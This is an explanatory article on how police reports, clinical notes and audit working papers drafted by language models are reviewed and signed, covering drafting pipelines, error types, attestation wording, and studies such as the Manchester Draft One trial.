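# Human sign-off on AI-drafted police reports, medical notes and audit papers

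## What are these records, and how does an AI come to draft them?

Police officers, clinicians and auditors write and sign records that other people act on. An officer describes an arrest, a doctor a patient's visit, and an auditor a check on a company's accounts. In the past few years, some of them have begun using a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, to write the first draft. They then check the draft, change it where needed and sign it.

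These records carry weight because the people who use them do not repeat the observations behind them. For example, a prosecutor who was not at the roadside relies on the police report to decide how to handle a case.

In the United States, a police report is generally the only written record of an arrest or a car crash, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Officers rely on it for details when they testify months later, insurers use it to assess liability, and investigators consult it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct. It may have its biggest effect in cases that never reach trial. *AI is writing police reports*, by the criminologists Fradella and White (2026), points out that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account that settles a case. An article in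 Policing Insight adds that in many lower-level cases, pre-trial detention, sentencing and even the revocation of probation are based on the report.

A patient's next doctor reads the clinical note to learn which drugs the patient takes and what the last doctor ruled out, and uses it to decide what to prescribe. Because the note also supports the bill, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether doctors at one health system billed more "relative value units" (the measure US payers use for a physician's services) after they took up AI drafting, and whether insurers denied their claims at a different rate.

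Audit working papers are less familiar because outsiders rarely see them. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and the working papers support that opinion by recording what the team tested, what evidence it looked at and what it concluded. If a junior auditor counts the pallets in a warehouse, the partner who signs the opinion relies on her paper rather than counting them himself, and the bank that lends to the company relies on the opinion.

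A *machine draft* is the AI's original text, before any human edit. The *signed record* is the version that a person signs and files, and an *attestation* is the signed statement in which that person vouches for it.

### From recording to filed record

In police work and medicine, AI usually drafts the record from audio. The COPS Office (2025), the community-policing arm of the US Department of Justice, described this process for two early products, Axon's Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes. The officer uploaded body-camera video to the cloud, and the software used only the audio because it could not interpret the images. In medicine, software called an *ambient scribe* records the visit with the patient's consent. A language model then turns the recording into a formatted note for the clinician to review, edit and sign, as *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes.

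A tool that works only from audio cannot report what the officer saw. A knife on the counter, a nod in answer to a question or a limp will be missing unless someone mentions it aloud, so departments encourage officers to narrate as they go. A medical note drafted this way will likewise omit a rash that the doctor looks at but doesn't describe. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* reports that officers in Alaska had to add the visual details themselves. Recording can also introduce material that doesn't belong, because the microphone picks up a television, a neighbour or a radio as readily as it picks up the suspect.

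Some products also analyse the video, though according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, turning video into accurate text is even harder. Others use no recording, and the officer instead types in the facts or answers spoken questions. That avoids picking up sound from a stray television, but the draft can then contain only what the officer remembered to mention.

Next, a speech-to-text system, which is separate from the language model, transcribes the audio. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, notes that such systems mistranscribe garbled audio and sometimes produce words nobody said, and that these errors can compound the language model's own. Accents and African-American vernacular make transcription less reliable, and it can fail altogether on other languages. One Oklahoma City report included the English-speaking victim's words but no dialogue from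 the person she had been dealing with, who spoke no English.

Axon customers quoted by the ACLU of North Dakota also report problems with noise. They say Draft One does worse in loud places or where people nearby are talking about something else, and with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents. British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* said errors were most frequent in consultations with several people in the room, in complex histories and in visits not held in English. GPs see only the finished draft, so their answers don't show whether an error came from a misheard word or a bad summary.

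The language model then writes a narrative from the transcript. A transcript is long and full of repetition and half-sentences, so the model has to leave some of it out, put events in order and connect them. When it connects them, it can add material that wasn't in the transcript. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law review article, lists "factual gap-filling" among the problems, and a research project at Carnegie Mellon University found an example in 2025. According to the input in an assault case, nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, and no reason was given. In the resulting report, the victim had *refused* to go. The cause may be that refusals of transport are presumably common in reports of this kind, and a model trained on which phrases tend to appear together will tend to produce the common phrase. A prosecutor might well read that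 refusal as a sign that the injuries were slight.

In the products that the COPS Office described, the officer first picks a category, such as a traffic violation or a domestic incident, and then receives a machine draft with bracketed prompts for details that such incidents usually call for. After a domestic call, Field Notes prompts for any children, their names and birth dates, and any injuries. The brackets help only with omissions that a template designer foresaw, so if the draft leaves out a detail peculiar to one incident, nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

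Human editing is the only stage at which someone who was there can add what the recording lacks, and much of the editing seems to consist of such additions. Before Oklahoma City police adopted Draft One, officers compared their own reports with the AI's. About half the drafts needed no changes, according to Jason Lucas, a detective there, and officers filled in missing information in the rest. But when the software drafts directly from the camera recording, officers read its version without first writing down their own impression of the event, and some critics think that first impression is evidence worth having.

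According to the COPS Office, the narrative ends with a disclosure that AI generated the report, and the officer then signs to attest that it is accurate. Signing changes none of the words, and a prosecutor reading the signed report cannot tell from the text alone which sentences the officer wrote, which he checked against memory and which he accepted without checking.

How a report is filed determines what anyone can reconstruct later. Some departments submit the report from within the vendor's system. In Aurora, Colorado, a police spokesman told Westword that an officer typically copies the draft into a Word document, edits it there and then transfers the text to the department's records system. Unless somebody also keeps the original draft, the signed record doesn't show what changed.

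An audit draft more often starts from documents, such as invoices, contracts and ledger extracts, than from a recording. This avoids errors in recording and transcribing speech. But the language model still selects and combines information from the documents, and the auditor still signs text that may include claims they don't support or omit things they do.

### The errors a draft can contain

A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement in a draft that nothing in the source supports. For example, a patient comes in about headaches and the doctor never asks about nausea, but the draft note includes the line "denies nausea".

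An *omission* is something important in the source that is missing from the draft. For example, the same patient might mention as she is leaving that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the note might not record an allergy.

*Misattribution* means assigning a real statement or act to the wrong person. For example, two brothers are arguing when the police arrive, and the younger one shouts "I pushed him first", but the draft records this as the older brother's confession.

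Reviewers would catch more mistakes in AI drafts if they read them as suspiciously as they would a stranger's writing. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. It matters for these records because a draft with a mistake usually looks as finished as one without.

Some errors are much easier for the reader to catch than others. In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two report-writing products, Code Four and Draft One, when a draft said that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had treated the film's dialogue as part of the incident. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Keel said in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*. The story spread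 widely the following month, helped by Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

The story is funny but slightly misleading as a warning, because no officer would sign a report in which a colleague becomes a frog. The Federation of American Scientists memo says such an error is harmless because it is so easy to detect, and that a different film might have produced a far more dangerous one. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft could have included a threat or a gunshot that never happened.

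The second case came from Australia, where an officer was testing Draft One on a past case. ABC News reported the result in October 2026, and Fradella and White recount it. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life. The officer checked the draft against the body-camera footage and found that the woman had denied this, saying "no threats or anything like that".

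The sentence about threats is grammatical and is what one expects in a report about a concealed gun, so an officer skimming the draft at the end of a shift would have no reason to question it. This officer caught it during a test, while looking for errors with the footage at hand. If the draft had gone through, a prosecutor could have thought the woman had witnessed threats that she had expressly denied.

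The Australian draft also counts against a common defence of these tools. Lucas, the Oklahoma City detective, told the COPS Office that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard; it's not creating evidence." The microphone did pick up the woman speaking about threats, but the draft left out the word "no".

Many errors in AI-drafted reports look trivial. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a report that was excellent except that it mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. Such an error may have no bearing on the suspect's guilt, but defence lawyers can use it to show that an officer who swears the report is accurate is wrong, and they can bring it up again whenever that officer testifies.

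### How many people use these tools

Figures on the use of police tools are rough. The most popular tool is Axon's Draft One, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Axon is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, so many departments can add report-writing to a contract they already have. By late 2026 hundreds of US departments were using Draft One, at most a few percent of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies. But roughly three quarters of those agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so the number of departments is a poor guide to how many reports begin as machine drafts.

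Local accounts suggest that police use of AI to draft reports is spreading from a small base. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found a "small but growing number" of departments in that state using AI. *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (rdnewsnow, 2026) reported that the RCMP, Canada's national police force, was piloting Draft One in Alberta and British Columbia in June 2026. The pilot covered everything from traffic tickets to serious offences, but excluded murder and other major crimes. Departments differ on which incidents they include. In early 2025, Oklahoma City used the tool only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Boulder, Colorado, had moved from minor incidents to using it for everything, including a sexual assault case.

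The attraction of AI drafting is that it could save time. In one survey, 62% of officers said they spent more than two hours a day on reports, and some vendors have claimed that AI cuts the work by 80% to 90%. But the most rigorous study that the Federation of American Scientists could point to found no reduction.

AI drafting is much more common in medicine. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, found that 28% of US physicians used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, an online platform for American medical professionals, asked its members only about voice-based tools such as ambient scribes, and found that use rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% in the winter of 2025–26. Doximity cautions that its sample does not represent all physicians,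 but its latest figure is close to the American Medical Association's.

British figures differ much more. In August 2025, 14% of 1,003 GPs surveyed were using ambient scribes. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reported that 40% of 598 GPs were using them. The two surveys drew on different samples, so growth in use probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Another 23% of the GPs in the later survey had stopped using a scribe. Current users used one in anywhere from 5% to all of their consultations.

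## What does the signature certify?

A person who signs a record can be making up to four claims. They may be confirming their identity as the person named in the signature. They may be adopting the text, which means they either wrote it or take someone else's words as their own. They may be claiming that the text is true, or at least that they believe it. And they may be accepting responsibility for the record, agreeing to answer for it if someone later challenges it.

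People who sign something often make only some of these claims. An office manager who signs for a parcel confirms who she is and accepts responsibility for the box, but makes no claim about its contents. A witness who signs a statement a detective typed up adopts the detective's wording and claims it is true.

AI drafting has little effect on how well a signature certifies who signed, since the officer or doctor still signs under their own login. It has much more effect on how well the signature certifies that the document is true, because the signer may be vouching for a sentence they never thought of.

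The four claims do not include having read the text. It is hard to vouch honestly for a page without reading it, but only some signing statements mention reading. With the others, anyone relying on the document has to assume the signer read it.

### What a police officer signs

Officers must type their name under an *acknowledgement statement*, the wording a product presents for the signer to accept, before they can copy a narrative out of Draft One or submit a report that contains one. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a default statement, which departments can replace with their own.

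The officer begins by acknowledging that "this report was generated using Draft One", from which a prosecutor can learn only that software was involved. Draft One also writes in the first person unless a department changes the setting, so the officer adopts sentences beginning with "I" that the software wrote.

Next, the officer states that they have "reviewed the report in detail". The wording doesn't specify what they reviewed it against, so an officer who reads every line but never opens the video can sign it truthfully. Some officers may not be able to open the video. When an administrator creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, permission to view video is off by default, although people in that role can still read transcripts and use Draft One. They can compare the draft only with the transcript it was written from. If the system transcribed "I never hit her" as "I nearly hit her",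 both documents will contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Departments can ask officers to certify less. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida has officers say that they reviewed the report, but not that they did so "in detail", according to the version of the statement that EFF obtained through a public records request.

The officer also claims to have "made any necessary edits", which, because of the word "any", can be true even if the officer changed nothing. In departments that keep their reports in another company's system, officers sign when they copy the text out of Axon's, and can keep editing after they paste it. Under the default wording, an officer who edits in Word afterwards, as officers in Aurora typically do, has already declared that the necessary edits were made. Axon also lets officers copy up to 250 characters at a time, up to a total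 of half the draft, before it asks them to sign.

In the most important clause, the one about truth, the officer states that they "believe it to be an accurate representation of my recollection" of the events. This claim about memory is reasonable to ask for, because witnesses can only report what they remember, and an officer who honestly misremembers the colour of a car hasn't lied.

But the clause fits an AI draft badly, because the draft comes from a recording and can contain things the officer doesn't remember. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado lists supplying details that officers may have forgotten as one of the tool's benefits. Suppose a draft quotes a passenger as saying "he's done this before", and the officer has no memory of it. If he plays the video and hears the words, he has good grounds for leaving the sentence in, but they come from the recording rather than his memory.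 The default wording has no place for him to say that he checked the quote but doesn't remember it.

By default, officers can generate drafts only from recordings assigned to them, but an optional setting lets a department allow them to use any recording they have permission to open, including a colleague's. An officer could then certify a narrative of an event she did not witness as an accurate account of her own recollection.

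In the last clause, the officer accepts responsibility for the report with the words "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." This is a promise about the future, not an oath. It also goes further than the previous clause, in which the officer said only that the report matches their memory. Boulder similarly goes from memory to accuracy in its public description, which tells residents that users must "sign off on the accuracy of a draft".

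In the audit trail, Axon records each of these signatures as "Signed for a Draft One liability disclosure", together with the full text of the statement. The label suggests that whoever designed the log thought of the signature mainly as a way of settling who is responsible. A department can also have the statement printed at the foot of the report. But Axon's default footer always uses Axon's own wording, even where the department has written a different statement for its officers to sign. A defence lawyer reading such a report would see a declaration that the officer never accepted. (Some American states now prescribe wording of their own, which a later section covers.)

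### When the officer is under oath

Axon's default statement doesn't mention perjury. Whether American officers swear to ordinary police reports varies by place. In King County, Washington, an officer must assert "under penalty of perjury" that the narrative is accurate, according to the county prosecutors' 2024 memo refusing AI-drafted narratives, which GeekWire published in full. The prosecutors expected officers to miss some errors because they were so small. They feared that an officer who missed one couldn't show that it was "an error of oversight, and not falsehood", because Axon kept no copy of the original draft. Axon has since added an option, off by default, to keep the draft.

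Elsewhere the ordinary report is unsworn, and officers swear to a separate document. When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must soon decide whether they had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. If they didn't, the person goes free. Minnesota's rule, published by the state legislature, allows 48 hours for the decision and requires the facts to be given under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. In Minneapolis, officers swear to the statement in front of a notary, and staff then attach the court form to the arrest report, according to the Minneapolis Police Department's *Felony and Gross Misdemeanor Arrest Report Requirements Public Information*. The US Constitution doesn't require a notary. In a 2004 case about a customs agent who had faxed his statement to a magistrate, Judge Graber held for a federal appeals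 court that signing under penalty of perjury counted as an "Oath or affirmation".

A court can treat a sworn document very differently from an unsworn one, even though the two may describe the same arrest in nearly the same words. In *Jv-114246 v. Superior Court*, a 1988 juvenile case in Arizona, the prosecutor swore to a petition based on an unsworn police report, and the state argued that this met the requirement for sworn evidence. The appeals court disagreed because the prosecutor had not investigated anything himself or helped prepare the report, so his oath added nothing to it.

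An officer who swears to an AI draft is in a better position than that prosecutor, because he was at the scene and can compare the draft with what he saw. This advantage covers only the sentences that he has checked or that describe something he remembers. With the rest, he is swearing to an account that came from somewhere else, much as the prosecutor did.

Axon's default settings block Draft One for felonies and for any incident that ended in an arrest, which excludes many of the cases where this would matter. Departments can lift both blocks, and an officer can then paste a sentence from an AI-drafted report into a sworn statement, where the oath will cover it.

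### What a clinician signs

Many of the rules for American clinicians come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS has one set of rules for hospitals that want to take part in Medicare and another for deciding whether to pay a claim.

Under the hospital rule, 42 CFR 482.24, in the edition CMS (2020) issued, the person responsible for a service, or for evaluating it, must authenticate each entry about it in the patient's record, on paper or electronically. Authenticating an entry means confirming it as one's own. The entry must also be legible, complete, dated and timed.

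CMS's *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009) says a hospital must make each author take "a specific action" to verify that the entry is accurate, and that it is either theirs or one for which they are responsible. A doctor can therefore authenticate a note that somebody else wrote, but must still verify that it is accurate.

Under the guidelines, a doctor also can't authenticate an entry that she is unable to review, for instance because nobody has transcribed it yet. Nobody may lend their electronic signature to a colleague, and a hospital can't treat a doctor's failure to object within a certain time as authentication. That last rule seems to exclude an ambient scribe that files its notes automatically unless the doctor intervenes by midnight.

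CMS tells its inspectors to check that medical notes are legible and complete, and that the right person authenticated them after they were created. The inspection steps don't include checking whether that person read the note, so a note can pass even if the doctor clicked "sign" two seconds after opening it.

The payment rules require less. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) tells the contractors who review Medicare claims that a handwritten signature signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". These are different things, and the "or" means a signature need not signify all four. If no law or coverage policy requires a signature, reviewers should ignore a missing one unless they need it to identify the author or doubt that the record is genuine.

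Many doctors already employ human scribes, who sit in on the visit and type the note but don't have to sign it. According to CMS, the doctor's signature affirms that "the note adequately documents the care provided". This is a weaker claim than saying the note is accurate, because a note could adequately document a knee examination, and justify the bill for it, while getting the patient's allergy wrong.

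CMS also offers a much stronger sample attestation for doctors who need to make up for a missing signature. The doctor attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge", and accepts that falsifying or omitting material facts may bring civil or criminal liability. She also attests that the entry accurately reflects "signatures/notations that I made". If an ambient scribe drafted the note and she only signed it, it is doubtful that she made the notations. CMS doesn't require this wording, so a careful doctor could change it.

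A medical student's note is a closer parallel to an AI draft, because the student may have composed it alone. According to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a doctor who relies on such a note doesn't have to rewrite it but must "review and verify (sign and date)" it. The parentheses make it look as if verifying the note means only signing and dating it.

CMS extended this guidance to AI in a version dated July 2025. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* summarises it as requiring a clinician to sign any record that another party transcribed, including AI or dictation software. But an ambient scribe does more than transcribe, because it also selects and rewords what was said.

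Some institutions describe the review in the note itself. A template from the University of Calgary (2026) states that the clinician "reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness". Unlike Axon's "any necessary edits", this wording is false whenever the clinician changes nothing, even if the draft needed no edits. Because the sentence comes from a template, it reads the same whether the clinician reviewed the note carefully or not at all.

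### What an auditor signs

An audit carries several signatures, and they certify different things. The highest-level signature is on the audit opinion, which investors and lenders read. In the United States, the accounting firm signs the opinion in its own name, and investors can look up the partner in charge in a separate filing. In Britain, the partner signs in their own name on behalf of the firm. In both countries, the signer gives an opinion, with "reasonable assurance", that the accounts are free of errors large enough to matter, but does not guarantee every figure.

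Sign-offs on the working papers that support the opinion are usually initials and a date. When the junior auditor who counted the pallets signs her paper as its preparer, she claims that she did the count and recorded what she found. Her manager then signs as reviewer, claiming to have looked at her paper and to be satisfied that it supports its conclusion, but not to have seen the pallets. Auditing standards, which a later section covers, require the papers to show who did the work and who reviewed it.

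AI drafting unsettles the preparer's sign-off most, because that sign-off has always meant "I did this". If software compares the invoices with the ledger and writes up the result, an auditor who signs as preparer may have done no more than a reviewer does.

The table sets out which claims come with each kind of record.

| Record | Identity | Adoption of the text | Truth | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
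| Draft One acknowledgement, default wording | Typed name | Yes, after "any necessary edits" | Officer believes it matches their recollection | Willing to testify |
| Ordinary police report, unsworn | Officer's name | Yes | Implied | Implied |
| Sworn probable-cause statement | Officer's name, sometimes before a notary | Yes | Sworn | Yes, under penalty of perjury |
| Clinical note, US hospital rules | Required | Own entry, or one they are responsible for | Author verifies that it is accurate | Yes |
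| Clinical note by a scribe, Medicare payment rules | Doctor's signature only | Yes | Note "adequately documents" the care | Yes |
| Audit working paper, preparer | Initials and date | Yes | Did the work and found this result | For that piece of work |
| Audit working paper, reviewer | Initials and date | No | Evidence supports the conclusion | For the review |
| Audit opinion | Firm, and in some countries the partner | Yes | An opinion, with reasonable assurance | Firm and partner |

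### Signing text that someone else drafted

None of these professions has ever required signers to write every word themselves. Doctors have dictated letters to typists for generations, and partners in accounting firms sign audit opinions based on working papers written by junior staff. Defenders of AI drafting can fairly ask why a language model should be treated differently.

The older arrangements were acceptable for different reasons. With dictation, the doctor composes the sentences and the typist only has to hear them correctly. When the doctor checks the letter, she compares it with what she said.

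A human scribe has more freedom than a typist, so rule-makers tried to limit it. CGS Medicare's *Non-Physicians Acting as Scribes for Physicians* (2012), guidance from a contractor that processes Medicare claims, describes the scribe as a "living recorder" who writes down the doctor's words and actions as they happen, and calls any other use of a scribe "inappropriate". It also quotes the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The Commission expects hospitals that use scribes to give them a job description, train them and assess their competence. It also expects the scribe's role and signature to be distinguishable from the doctor's. CMS itself is less strict, and tells doctors that they needn't document who transcribed an entry.

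CGS Medicare is even stricter about staff who contribute on their own. If a nurse updates the patient's medical history and the doctor doesn't review and address the update, the doctor can't count it towards the level of visit she bills. CGS reasons that the update doesn't reflect the doctor's work.

The safeguard is different with junior auditors. The junior did the work, initialed it, and usually sits nearby, so a reviewer who finds the pallet count surprising can ask her whether she counted the back row.

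An ambient scribe or a report-writing tool fits none of these cases exactly. It works from a recording of what people said, as a typist does, but it composes the sentences itself. It condenses a conversation, as a human scribe does, but without visual cues such as a patient's wince. It also can't be questioned the way a junior auditor can. If a doctor asks a chatbot why the note contains "denies nausea", she will get a fluent answer, but the model composes it on the spot, with no memory of the visit.

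People also raise doubts without being asked. A good scribe will say, "You told her the left knee, but you were examining the right one." Software does a little of this. Before writing a draft, Draft One suggests details the officer might add, and it leaves bracketed gaps in the draft where the audio lacked information. But these prompts mostly concern missing information, and the software gives no similar warning when it gets a sentence wrong.

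The best reply to these concerns is that the recording the AI worked from survives. It doesn't fade within days as a human scribe's memory does, and a signer who can replay the moment has better evidence than a colleague's assurance. Axon's evidence system shows the recording and transcript beside the text while the officer edits. It would be hard to argue that asking a scribe is a better way to check a disputed quotation than listening to the recording.

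That reply holds only if somebody keeps the recording and the signer uses it. If a clinic deletes the audio soon after the visit, the doctor can't replay it and has no scribe to ask. Police usually keep the video, but not everything in a Draft One narrative comes from it. Officers can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes the draft, and Axon logs that they did so but doesn't store what they added. If a sentence in the draft has no basis in the recording, only the officer's memory can settle whether he supplied it or the software made it up.

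The comparison with dictation and scribes holds fairly well for a doctor who reads the note the same afternoon, while she still remembers the visit well, but it is much weaker for an officer who signs at the end of a long shift without opening the video.

### Signing without reading

People signed documents without reading them long before language models existed. Two American cases show what such a signature can falsely certify, even when the document is largely correct.

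In 2010, lawyers defending homeowners against foreclosure uncovered what became known as robo-signing. In many states, a lender could repossess a house only after filing an affidavit, a sworn written statement in which an employee declared personal knowledge of the loan and the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. He checked little beyond the figures, and notaries falsely certified that he had signed in front of them. GMAC and several other large lenders halted foreclosures while they reviewed their paperwork.

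GMAC described the defects as technical, and many of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. But Stephan falsely swore that he knew the facts personally. The notary's certificate was also false, because it recorded an oath that he hadn't taken in the notary's presence. Stephan's identity was never in doubt, and he plainly meant to adopt the documents.

The other case involved no oath. In March 2023, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on how the health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. A computer system flagged claims if the test or treatment wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and former employees said they did so without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

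Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the review took place after patients had received care, so nobody went without treatment because of it.

If the former employees were right, many of the denials may still have been correct under Cigna's policies, but the signatures on them implied something false. A patient who receives a denial in a doctor's name will assume that the doctor considered the case and made a medical judgement, when the doctor had approved the output of a sorting program.

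Whether someone who signs an accurate draft without reading it has made a false statement depends on what the signature certifies. An officer who accepts Draft One's default wording without reading the draft has made a false statement, even if the whole narrative is correct, because he has declared that he reviewed it in detail. A doctor who signs an accurate AI-drafted note unread to support a Medicare claim may have stated nothing false, since her signature affirms only that the note adequately documents the care. She has still broken the hospital rules, which required her to verify that the entry was accurate. An auditor who initials an unread working paper as its reviewer has falsely claimed to have reviewed it.

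## Do police officers review the drafts they sign?

As of December 2026, nobody had published a large study comparing machine drafts with the reports officers signed and with video of the same incidents. Without one, nobody can say how many errors officers catch or miss before signing. Researchers have mostly measured how long AI-assisted reports take to write and what other readers think of them.

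Measuring what share of errors officers catch requires the draft, the signed report and the video. Suppose that 100 drafts contain 40 errors between them, and officers correct 30, or three quarters. Someone who checks the signed reports against the video will find only the 10 that remain. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports will show the 30 corrections, mixed in with changes of style, but not the 10 errors that officers missed.

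The drafts are usually unavailable for comparison because Axon, which makes Draft One, doesn't keep them by default. The signed reports can't replace them, since EFF found that they often don't show which parts AI wrote. Even one department that used Draft One had trouble telling, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's scholarship, because its officers had mixed the software's text with their own. Boulder has tried a monthly audit of AI-drafted reports against video, which can find errors left in the reports but can't show how many the officers removed.

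Researchers also need the police to give them access to the records. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI tools that analyse police video, points out that the police hold the footage, the AI's output and the logs, while defendants and witnesses see them only through legal disclosure. It criticises evaluations of such tools for measuring user acceptance and time saved, and not whether the output is true to the evidence. Video is also limited because the camera records from the officer's position, so it can't settle whether he was right to add something that happened behind him.

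### An exercise with planted errors

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2025 exercise at Carnegie Mellon University, described in the Federation of American Scientists memo. Researchers asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained fabrications, omissions and "event swaps", which put events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these problems. One report wrongly described a suspect as holding a knife when the police encountered him.

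The officers were in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI-generated text. They were also correcting prewritten reports, whereas an officer who had faced the suspect would probably remember whether there was a knife. The memo gives no miss rate. So the exercise shows that experienced officers can miss a serious error even when correcting the report is their whole task, but it can't show how often this happens on duty.

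Having been at the scene may help officers less when a draft puts events in the wrong order. The order can decide whether a search was lawful, for example if the driver agreed to it only after the officer opened the car door. An officer who remembers both events may not notice that the draft has reversed them.

### A trial that measured speed

The best-known experiment on Draft One tested whether it saves time. For *No Man’s Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They preregistered the trial, committing to a method of analysis in advance. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then compared 755 reports from the two groups.

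The AI did not significantly change how long reports took. The researchers also compared how the two groups' times changed, using 6,084 reports over a full year, and again found no time savings from the AI.

This surprised Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who had been telling police executives to expect one. Axon was advertising that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the number came from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, and Adams thought it "flimsy" because it was based on officers' own estimates.

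The result could mean that officers do review the drafts. If software writes a draft in seconds and the officer still needs as long as before, he may spend the difference checking it. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the trial, told Proof News that officers probably spent the time verifying and correcting drafts, and on data entry that the AI couldn't do. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes a similar account from Forbes in July 2026, in which officers were cutting irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding important facts that the software had missed. Barter said "it was just easier to type the report themselves."

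Barter was in a good position to know, but the trial didn't measure any of this. It recorded only the minutes between an officer opening a report in the records system and submitting it to a supervisor. Those minutes also include typing in addresses, answering the radio and getting coffee. An officer who checked every line could have the same total as one who accepted the draft at once and then spent half an hour on the rest of the form.

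The trial probably couldn't have detected whether officers read their drafts. Manchester's reports had previously taken about 55 minutes on average, with enormous variation, and the researchers planned the trial to detect a change of 10 minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, even a 1,200-word narrative takes only five minutes to read. If every officer in the AI group had skipped the reading, the average would have changed by less than the trial was designed to detect. But the trial should have detected a difference if most officers had replayed half an hour of footage before signing.

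A time saving would have been equally weak evidence of carelessness, because reading a page takes less time than writing it. Axon told Proof News, in response to the research, that Draft One saved officers 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes a report. An officer who saved that much time could have checked the draft carefully or not read it at all.

Officers in a trial may also be more careful than officers in general. Manchester's officers knew they were in a study, and their training repeatedly stressed that they must review and verify the drafts. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, says in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RTI International, that people watch a new tool's output closely and "then they get comfy". The product has also changed since Manchester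 tested a version built on GPT-4, and language models have improved a great deal. Officers may well put less effort into looking for errors when there are fewer to find.

Asking officers how carefully they read isn't a reliable substitute. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, surveyed the Manchester officers after the trial, and 48% of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Some of them may have been right, since an average saving of zero can include gains for some officers and losses for others. But it seems likely that many misjudged how long they had spent, and it is harder to judge how thoroughly they had read a draft. Barter explains the mistake by saying that using the tool involves "a lot less thinking", which feels like saving time. This fits poorly with his view that officers spent their time verifying, because checking a draft properly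 takes a fair amount of thinking.

### Two blind studies of finished reports

Adams and his co-authors later recruited 92 outside reviewers to judge reports from the same trial. All were sergeants or above, and they had spent an average of almost 22 years in jobs that involved approving reports. They rated 80 reports without being told which 20 had been written with Draft One. They made 354 evaluations, four or five per report.

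The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports, and they rated the two kinds of report about equal in overall quality. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Based on the figure the ACLU quotes from Adams, the gap is large enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th in rated accuracy.

The statistical evidence for that gap is moderate. The p-value was .038, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two kinds of report were equally accurate. But accuracy was one of six qualities that the reviewers rated. If the six ratings were independent and the reports didn't truly differ on any of them, at least one would reach a p-value that low about a fifth of the time. The evidence is stronger because the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. If each result were a coin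 toss, all six would land on the same side only about once in 32 tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the ratings aren't independent. A sergeant who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on everything.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers judged accuracy from the reports alone, without checking them against footage. They could spot a contradiction, a gap in the timeline or a sentence that didn't sound like an officer, but not an invented threat that fit the rest of the story. The Australian draft that turned "no threats" into threats would probably have scored well. The AI-assisted reports also used longer words and were harder to read, which might have lowered their scores even where every fact was right.

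Still, the officers who wrote these reports were told in training to correct the drafts. If the accuracy gap is real, their editing didn't bring the AI-assisted reports up to the standard of ordinary ones. This is the best evidence so far that review falls short, but it is indirect and based on 20 reports from one department.

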